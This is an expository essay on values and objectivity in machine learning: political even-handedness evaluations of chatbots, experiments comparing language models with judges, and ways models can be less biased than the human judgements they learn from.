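In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg thinks that Johnson is too quick to conclude that moral values are present because assumptions are needed, since an assumption may simply be a belief about the subject. He divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and task-specific assumptions, and argues that designers can have factual reasons for both.

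One common rule is to pick, from a permitted set of models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Mathematicians have proved that this model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best in the set, provided that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, the set is simple enough, and there is enough data. This is a reason to use the rule whatever one's politics. Simplicity is not a matter of taste here, because the proof requires it.

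The proof does not determine which set of models a designer should permit. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm does well in every possible situation, so the designer has to make assumptions about the task. Sterkenburg's example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it on the assumption that a shape detector useful in one part of an image will be useful in other parts, which is a belief about images that can be true or false.

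Johnson connects her argument to the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nothing ultimately justifies the belief that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg also objects to this connection. If Hume was right, he argues, moral values cannot supply the justification either, and its absence gives no reason to think that they must.

Sterkenburg does not conclude that models are value-free. LeCun's team chose a measure of error that suited their training method, which could not work with a plain count of mistakes. They used digits from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and had to judge that these were representative enough. The facts did not determine either choice. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such convenience counts as a value in Johnson's ethical and social sense. He also does not refute the argument from inductive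 risk, which he notes philosophers generally consider the strongest.

Premise 1 is therefore true but proves less than Johnson needs. Premise 2 is true of some assumptions but not others. A belief about how handwriting looks, for example, is not a political commitment. Premise 3 is true of any system that turns predictions into decisions, including those that select applicants or flag benefit claims. For those systems, it supports the conclusion even without premise 2.

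The conclusion is a weaker objection to algorithms than it may seem. People who disagree about where to put a threshold can still agree on how often a model's predictions come true. The argument also applies to human decision-makers, who must weigh the same errors and seldom say how they do it. An algorithm's designers can at least put their choice in writing. In a model of reoffending that Johnson discusses, the statisticians Johndrow and Lum required the same spread of predictions for black and white defendants. They gave as their reason that rearrest records are biased against black people, and left the choice for "policymakers and ethicists" to evaluate.

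### Measuring political even-handedness

Objectivity is harder to test when chatbots answer political questions. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. A prediction of rearrest can be checked against what happens later, but no later event will show whether an answer about abortion was balanced. The relevant sense of objectivity here is value-neutrality, which Douglas describes as being "reflectively centrist". She recommends it when values legitimately conflict, as when protecting industrial jobs conflicts with preventing pollution. She rejects it when one end of the range of values is racist or sexist, because racism is not something to balance against other values.

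Both companies published measurements in late 2025, when the subject was already political. President Trump had issued an executive order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Briefly, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*), and Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's work as part of an ideological fight over how chatbots should discuss politics.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A language model then grades the answers for five faults:

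- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

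OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes and code, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a method closer to an audit study. The researchers sent each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covered one subject from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

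On a separate measure, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. A model can therefore treat two sides equally by writing a one-sided essay for each. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4.

Newer models have replaced all six. Anthropic still tests for the same quality, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

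The small differences between the leading models mean little. Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions it gives them on its website, including one to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably change the results. Claude also did the grading, which could have favored Anthropic's models, but it gave two competitors higher scores.

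When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, it agreed with the original grader about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. In Douglas's terms, the graders' verdicts have considerable concordant objectivity. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a slant. They can also apply different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

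A more serious criticism is that balance and accuracy can conflict. Suppose one user asks for evidence that a tax cut paid for itself, another asks for evidence that it did not, and nearly all the research supports the second. An honest model would give the second user a much stronger case, and could lose marks on a test that rewards similar strength of evidence. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, but the even-handedness score does not measure that. OpenAI asks for balance only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. This avoids the problem in principle, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and the two sides often disagree about that.

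The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff objects to the whole line of research. In a passage quoted in Briefly, he complains that by treating left-leaning tendencies in models as a defect, researchers are "actively arguing against AI alignment", the effort to make models helpful, honest and harmless. His argument depends on the claim that honesty and harmlessness lead to left-leaning answers, which a conservative would dispute. But he is right that moving a model towards the political centre is a moral choice, and that it may conflict with its designers' other aims.

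The political centre also depends on the country. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes, and Anthropic also concentrated on US politics. An answer halfway between Democrats and Republicans on healthcare could look partisan in a country where every large party supports public insurance. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

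One alternative is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Asking users avoids relying on a company's own grader, but it measures only whether people accept an answer. They may also trust a chatbot because it leaves out facts they would dislike.

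## AI judges that follow the law and ignore sympathy

Unlike a chatbot's answer to a political question, a judge's verdict can be compared with an outside standard, the law. Researchers have therefore tested language models as judges by taking a legal case and varying one thing that should affect the verdict, such as a precedent, and another that should not, such as how likeable the defendant is. Several models have been better than human judges at responding only to the first, but fairness may require more of a judge than that.

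### A war crimes appeal

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed the first of these experiments for people. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal modelled on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army, who had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards those crimes. The US judges had to decide whether the law requires specific direction.

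Spamann and Klöhn made four versions of the case by varying the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a real precedent under which specific direction is unnecessary, so the conviction should stand, while the others received one that requires it, so the conviction should fall. The researchers also replaced Perišić with either an invented Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or an invented Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither precedent was binding, but a judge would normally have followed the one provided. The defendant's later conduct had no obvious bearing on his guilt.

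They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times for each version. The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the study's reported differences between groups.

| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favours upholding | 98% | 92% | 65% |
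| Precedent favours overturning | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

The defendant's character strongly affected the judges' decisions but had no significant effect on those of the students or GPT-4o. The groups disagreed most when a sympathetic defendant faced a precedent for conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite of the verdict they had entered, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

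But GPT-4o often failed to follow precedent. When the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it about three times in four, more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards upholding verdicts because real appeal courts usually do. The judges' figures are uncertain. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them, which is hard to explain except as chance in a small sample, and they had only an hour to decide.

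Lawyers call a judge who decides by legal rules alone a formalist. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences, and many realists think they should. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide like a realist. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant to his guilt. When they told it to reason as a legal realist in the case where the defendant was sympathetic and precedent favored conviction, it again upheld the conviction and added policy reasons.

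They also ran six other models, each at two randomness settings. Most decided more like the students than like the judges. Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, as did GPT-4.1 at one setting, so language models don't always ignore it.

### A car accident in Kansas

Few judges hear war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism*. Spamann and another legal scholar, Daniel Klerman, had already given the case to 61 US federal judges. In it, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She can recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

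The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a clear rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic, so a paramedic in one version might be a drug dealer in another.

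Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each of the eight versions, and it reached the expected answer in all 200 runs. The table shows how often each decision-maker departed from the law as Klerman and Spamann defined it.

| Decision-maker | Departures from the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| o4-mini | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% |
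| Federal judges | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Sympathy had no measurable effect on any of the models or, this time, on the judges. Among these nine decision-makers, the most advanced models followed the law most strictly, though stronger models have since appeared.

The judges' departure rate of 48 per cent is high, but Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was an error. The South Dakota standard, which applied in the versions given to 48 of the 61 judges, lets a court weigh other connections, such as where the injured person received treatment. The Wyoming rule is clear, and 3 of the 13 judges given those versions departed from it, or 23 per cent. That is still much worse than GPT-5's rate, but 13 judges are too few for a reliable estimate.

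Many of the South Dakota departures were nevertheless plain mistakes. In 14 of the 26, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states, because the driver had moved after the accident, but the legal test is where they lived when it happened.

GPT-4.1 failed in a different way, with no noise in its decisions but half of them wrong. It was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, apparently because it applied the law of the friends' home state whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in.

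### Law or justice, but not both

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) directly tested what a model does when the legal answer seems unjust, which neither of the experiments above did. Their six experiments used short written cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

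People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the outcome, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Prompting the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

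People sometimes give up a contractual right, or even share a loss, when the other party falls into real hardship. In a related experiment, GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*.

This makes the wording of the instructions very important. A human judge who feels a conflict between law and justice has to weigh them in each case, but whoever tells these models to "follow the law" or "do justice" has largely settled the conflict for every case before anyone has read the facts. All three models are old by now, and a newer one might balance law and justice better, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were stricter about the law than the models before them.

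### When a judge should depart from a rule

One reading of these experiments is that the judges were wrong. People plan their lives around published rules, and two people with the same case should get the same result. A judge who replaces the legislature's rule with a personal view of justice makes rulings harder to predict and less consistent.

On the other reading, good judges depart from a rule when following it would be unjust, so a machine that cannot do this is a worse judge. Posner and Saran lean towards this view in their first study. They argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, anyone who thinks it did better than the judges must also think that students make better judges than professionals. That doesn't follow, because experience might make judges better at assessing a witness or running a trial but no better at ignoring sympathy for a likeable defendant. Students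 could be better at that one task without being better judges overall.

Aristotle gave the second reading a stronger defence in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws have to be general, but human affairs are too varied for any general rule to fit them all. The legislator writes for the usual case, knowing that the rule will sometimes go wrong. When it does, the judge should correct it by deciding as the legislator would have if he had known of the case. Aristotle called this correction equity and compared it to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Equity is part of justice, but it does not allow the judge to ignore the law, because he has to carry out the legislator's purpose and not replace it.

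The hardest version of the accident case tests both readings. The court is in Wyoming, the accident happened in Kansas, and both friends lived in Nebraska. Under Wyoming's rule, Kansas law applies, and its cap costs Parker $500,000. GPT-5 applied the cap every time. Of the five judges who had this version, three applied the cap and two avoided it by invoking a public policy exception.

Anyone who thinks that those two judges erred can point out that the disagreement would make Parker's compensation depend on which judge she got. Her friend's debts would also depend on the judge, since he would have to pay about half of the full award himself.

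Equity gives the two judges less support than it first seems to. A cap on damages matters only when someone's losses exceed it, so the Kansas legislature must have expected cases like Parker's. A judge who lifts the cap for her is disagreeing with the legislature, not handling a case it failed to foresee. The judges would have a better argument against Wyoming's own rule, which may fit badly when two friends from one state have an accident in another. South Dakota's courts replaced the same rule with a standard that can take such facts into account.

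In 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the right to a jury trial. The two judges' discomfort therefore had some basis in law. But the court's ruling helped later claimants as well, and the court gave public reasons that other lawyers could dispute. That is a better way to correct a bad law than for individual trial judges to avoid it when they feel strongly enough. GPT-5's approach is therefore better in this case, provided that some other court is willing to reconsider the law, which would not happen if every court simply applied the rules it was given.

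Equity is an even weaker defense of the judges' decisions in the war crimes appeal. A legislator might well let remorse shorten a sentence, but would be very unlikely to make guilt depend on it. Unlike the two judges in the Wyoming case, who stated their exception openly, these judges did not mention sympathy in their reasons, so a higher court could not have reviewed its influence.

Fairness in court requires more than following rules, because somebody has to recognise when a rule does not fit a case. These experiments give little evidence that the judges did this when they departed from the law. Some were confused about the facts or the law, some apparently responded to a defendant's character, and only a few gave a reason that equity could support.

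### Whether the machines are consistent

If a model's main advantage is treating like cases alike, it should give the same answer to the same question each time. Katz and Zamir found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that all the models it tested chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The study also treats this as a sign of accuracy, but any bias the judges share would be in their average too.

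Other tests have produced much worse results, mostly on a narrower task. Many US judges interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, the way a typical English speaker would understand it. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that chatbots might help determine that meaning, after a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping".

Carissa Chen, a student of economics and law, tested whether models could do this reliably. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, she put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in more than 800,000 queries. Their answers changed over time and in response to irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected whether it classed a tomato as a vegetable.

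In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways for each. A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The test was severe, since one wording asked whether the model disagreed that a person was not covered, which would confuse many people too. Most of the models were also small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages. GPT-4, the best of them, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes.

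Newer models are more consistent in at least one respect. When Posner and Saran repeated their war crimes experiment on GPT-4o, with settings that should have reproduced the same outputs, 24 of the 100 verdicts changed. In the accident case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same verdict in every run of a given version of the case. GPT-5 still did so when the researchers changed its instructions to say it was taking part in an experiment.

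This does not refute Chen, because the tasks are different. The accident case came with full legal arguments and, as its designers saw it, one correct answer. Chen's questions were about the meanings of words and often came with much less information. A model could be reliable on the first task and erratic on the second. But her results date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

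Even if each model were consistent, different models might disagree. In the Wyoming cases, GPT-5 was always right and GPT-4.1 always wrong, so the court's choice of model would have decided who won. Instructions can also affect models in opposite ways. When researchers told models to act as a client's attorney in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Claude Opus 4.1 became 24.4 percentage points more inclined to break a contract and Gemini 2.5 Pro became 21 points less inclined, while GPT-5 did not change.

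Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, accept that courts could become more consistent, and gain a kind of mechanical objectivity, if they all used one model with one set of instructions. But the model's developers would then make the value judgements that judges make now, through choices of training data and design that the people in court could not see. If judges could choose their own models and wordings, they might keep asking until they got the answer they wanted.

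Pruss and Allen also argue that some legal disagreements have no factual answer. In 2020 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. Justices who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of the text reached opposite conclusions, partly because they disagreed about whether attitudes in 1964 were relevant. A model that consistently gave one side's answer would not show that this side was right.

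They would let judges consult a model much as they consult a dictionary, but never let it decide the question before the court. Posner and Saran are more permissive and can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. The reviewing judge could correct the rare case that the rule does not fit, but only by reading the file closely enough to notice it, and automation bias makes such close reading less likely.

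## How a model can be fairer than the judgements it learned from

Several language models were less influenced by a defendant's likeability than federal judges were, even though the models learned mostly from text that people wrote. This conflicts with the familiar argument, often shortened to "bias in, bias out", that a model trained on biased judgements must be as biased as the people who made them.

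The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. According to Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the company trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was marking down CVs for technical jobs if they contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", as well as graduates of two women's colleges. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that when a tool looks for CVs that resemble the ones in its training data, "reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is virtually guaranteed".

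Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A model that predicts people's judgements makes the same errors as those people.
2. The label that the model learns to predict is a human judgement.
3. The model learns from all the assessors alike, whether or not they are biased.
4. The model's inputs reveal whatever the assessors were biased about.
5. Therefore a model trained on biased judgements is as biased as the assessors.

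All four premises were more or less true of the admissions program at St George's. Franglen fitted it to the selectors' gradings, treated the selectors as one group, and gave it each applicant's surname and place of birth. But designers can make a model fairer than its assessors by making any of the last three premises false. The first is often false already, though this helps fairness less than it might seem to.

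### Averaging many assessors

A model can make fewer errors than the people it learned from if those people make different errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on records of online games without giving them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another only from players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

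The improvement depended on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks something other than its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, an ideal model would play each move as often as the people in its data did, including blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model could not beat the best of those players. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move is usually sound. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

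As with the panel of three recruiters, though, a vote cannot remove a shared bias, and the problem gets worse with more voters. Suppose 100 selectors score a man and a woman who both deserve 14 points out of 20. Each selector's score is off by a random amount, typically about 2 points, and they all also mark the woman down by 1 point. The pass mark is 13.5. If the random errors follow a bell curve, a single selector passes the man about 60 per cent of the time and the woman about 40 per cent.

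Now suppose a model gives each applicant the average of all 100 scores. Averaging 100 independent errors divides their typical size by √100, or 10, so the noise falls from 2 points to 0.2. The model scores the man at about 14 and the woman at about 13. It passes him more than 99 per cent of the time and her less than 1 per cent.

The model is much more accurate than a selector by the usual measure, mean squared error. For the woman, this is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 for the model and 1² + 2² = 5 for one selector. The model is also much less fair, because she loses the chance of passing that the noise in selectors' judgements gave her. The effect is this large only because both applicants are close to the pass mark, as many are in a competitive selection.

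*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar improvement in a test with invented facts. Its 100 simulated experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. But real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and prejudice is usually an error of this kind.

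### Predicting something other than the judgement

A designer who distrusts the assessors can train the model on a label other than their judgements, but that label may also be biased, even if nobody thinks of it as a judgement.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The program did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most.

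The full article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, compares 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The program predicted costs well for both groups, and Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score above which the program automatically identified patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

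The cause was label bias. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to get to a doctor, and that discrimination and distrust also reduced the care they received. A medical bill therefore reflects many human decisions about who gets treated, even though it is not itself a judgement of anyone's health. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

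The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model that predicted illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the model that predicted cost. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, changing what the program predicted reduced its bias by 84 per cent.

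The original program left the decision on many patients to doctors, who could have corrected it but in practice corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, and picking those the illness model rated sickest would have made it 26.9 per cent.

A new label can also reveal something experts have missed. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Or the standard scale for grading X-rays, which doctors developed decades ago on white British patients, might overlook some of the damage.

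Researchers in the United States tested this by training a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients, using each patient's own pain score as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. On X-rays from 1,295 other patients, the standard grade accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43 per cent. A network trained to predict the radiologists' grades would have learned to miss the same damage the radiologists missed.

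The patients in the training data also mattered. A version trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade did, while versions trained on equally large but diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much. If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade to decide who might need knee surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11 to 22 per cent.

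That last figure comes from a simulation, and nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network also explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 per cent for the grade, and the researchers could not say which features of the image it used. Pain scores are human judgements too, and people may describe the same pain differently. But using only the X-ray, the network still predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it had learned more than how to recognise Black patients.

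### When biased selection favours the people it harmed

Employers and police forces often have an outcome they could use as a label, such as a recruit's performance or the result of a search, but only for people whom somebody chose to hire or search. Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on these records can reverse the prejudice behind those choices instead of inheriting it.

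In their model, officers search anyone whose chance of carrying contraband seems to exceed some threshold, and prejudice leads them to set a lower threshold for Black people. The officers also notice things that never enter the records, such as nervous behaviour. Suppose half of the people in each group are nervous, and 40 per cent of nervous people and 10 per cent of calm people carry contraband. The officers search every Black person but only the White people who are nervous.

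| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Actually carrying contraband | 25% | 25% |
| Searched by officers | 50% | 100% |
| Searches that find contraband | 40% | 25% |

A model that predicts whether an officer will search somebody reproduces the officers' prejudice, rating Black people twice as likely to need searching. But a model trained on the completed searches to predict contraband rates White people as the greater risk. More prejudiced officers search Black people less selectively, which lowers the risk that this second model assigns to Black people. In hiring, managers who accept only outstanding Black applicants leave records in which Black recruits do unusually well.

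Rambachan and Roth do not claim that the reversed model is fair. In the example, it puts the rate for White people at 40 per cent, when the true rate is 25. The reversal also disappears if an analyst counts everyone the officers did not search as innocent. The recorded rate for White people then drops to 20 per cent, and Black people again look more dangerous.

The proof assumes that the outcome is recorded correctly. That assumption would fail if officers planted evidence on Black suspects or ignored it on White ones. Rearrest is similarly doubtful as a label because it depends on whom the police watch. The result therefore refutes the claim that biased decisions always produce a biased model, but it gives designers no reason to rely on the reversal.

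### Learning from the best decision-makers

Where no better label exists, a designer can still choose whose judgements the model learns from. Sometimes the designer doesn't need to choose. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform two experts without any majority vote if each expert writes mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions and 50 per cent of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each is right 70 per cent of the time across the two subjects. If each supplies 80 per cent of the training answers in their own field, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the training data is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of the time in both subjects.

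Prejudice isn't filtered out this way. A recruiter who judges foreign applicants unfairly doesn't usually read fewer of their files, because employers tend to hand out files by workload. The designer has to do the filtering, and Stanford Engineering's *Which is more fair* describes a method proposed by the computer scientists Jure Leskovec and Hima Lakkaraju. They would study the past records of the people whose decisions go into the training data and, in Leskovec's words, "give proven decision makers additional weight".

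In the earlier hiring example, the typical recruiter had a 15-point gap between local and foreign names, and the best recruiter had a 4-point gap. A model that reproduced an equal mixture of their decisions would have a gap of 9.5 points. If the best recruiter's decisions made up four-fifths of the training data, the gap would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.2 points.

Leskovec and Lakkaraju developed the idea while studying bail. They trained models on the decisions of the most lenient judges, who release the most defendants and so leave the fullest record of how defendants behave after release. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), work of this kind shows that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. Leskovec and Lakkaraju think the approach could work elsewhere. A bank worried that it avoids poor neighbourhoods could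 train its model on profitable loans its staff had made there. A hospital could learn from the doctors who best judge which patients with a wheeze can safely go home without an expensive asthma drug.

It is hard to know who the best decision-makers are. A lenient judge is not necessarily fair, and a recruiter with 20 good hires may have been lucky. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good record, and if the employer ranks its recruiters by their supervisors' opinions, the supervisors' prejudices enter the model instead. Even with a perfect ranking, a model that only copies the best recruiter keeps that recruiter's 4-point gap.

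### Restricting what the model can use

The remaining way to stop a model from reproducing the assessors' prejudices is to withhold the characteristics they were prejudiced against. At St George's, leaving out the surname and place of birth would have prevented the penalty for non-European names. A modern model may process the whole file, which contains many more clues to those characteristics. Amazon edited its tool to ignore "women's" and similar terms, but people who had worked on it told Dastin that this could not guarantee fairness. The tool also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

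*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measured how much prejudice passes through clues like these, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Each application included a CV, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored every application from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17.

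Researchers usually cannot measure label bias directly, because they do not know what the unbiased labels would have been. Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the officers' scores as the truth and adding a bias of known size. They raised each man's score by a random amount averaging *b* points and lowered each woman's by a random amount with the same average. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5. With *b* = 1, a man and a woman who deserved equal scores would differ by 2 points on average.

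They then turned each application into an *embedding*, a list of about 1,000 numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They left out any field that stated the applicant's gender. Ridge regression, a standard statistical model, learned to predict the biased scores from these numbers.

To test the result, the researchers ran an audit study on the model. They used language models to rewrite each application as a man's and as a woman's, changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and memberships of single-sex organisations. They measured the model's bias as the average difference between its scores for the male and female versions.

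### The inheritance formula

A model that minimises its errors on biased scores will add to each applicant's deserved score whatever bias it expects. Let π be the probability, judging from the embedding, that the applicant is a man. The expected bias is then +*b* with probability π and −*b* with probability 1 − π, which comes to *b*(2π − 1). Rewriting a woman's application as a man's raises π, so the difference between the two versions is:

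bias of the model = baseline + 2*b* × (π for the male version − π for the female version)

The baseline is the difference the model would show if it had learned from the original scores. Isley and colleagues estimated it at −0.64, a slight bias against men. They estimated the average change in π at 0.91, so rewriting the application almost completely changed which gender the embedding indicated. For *b* = 1, the model's bias is 2 × 0.91 − 0.64 = 1.18, so the same application would score about 1.2 points higher as a man's than as a woman's. The baseline is uncertain by 0.56 points either way, so the true bias could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 1.7.

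The formula makes the fourth premise of the inheritance argument precise. If the inputs revealed nothing about gender, the change in π would be zero, and the model would inherit none of the added bias, however large. With embeddings, the model inherited 91 per cent of the added bias.

The researchers assumed the programme would admit the 20 per cent of applicants whom the model rated highest. As *b* rose, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, to practically zero at *b* = 2.5. The average deserved score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

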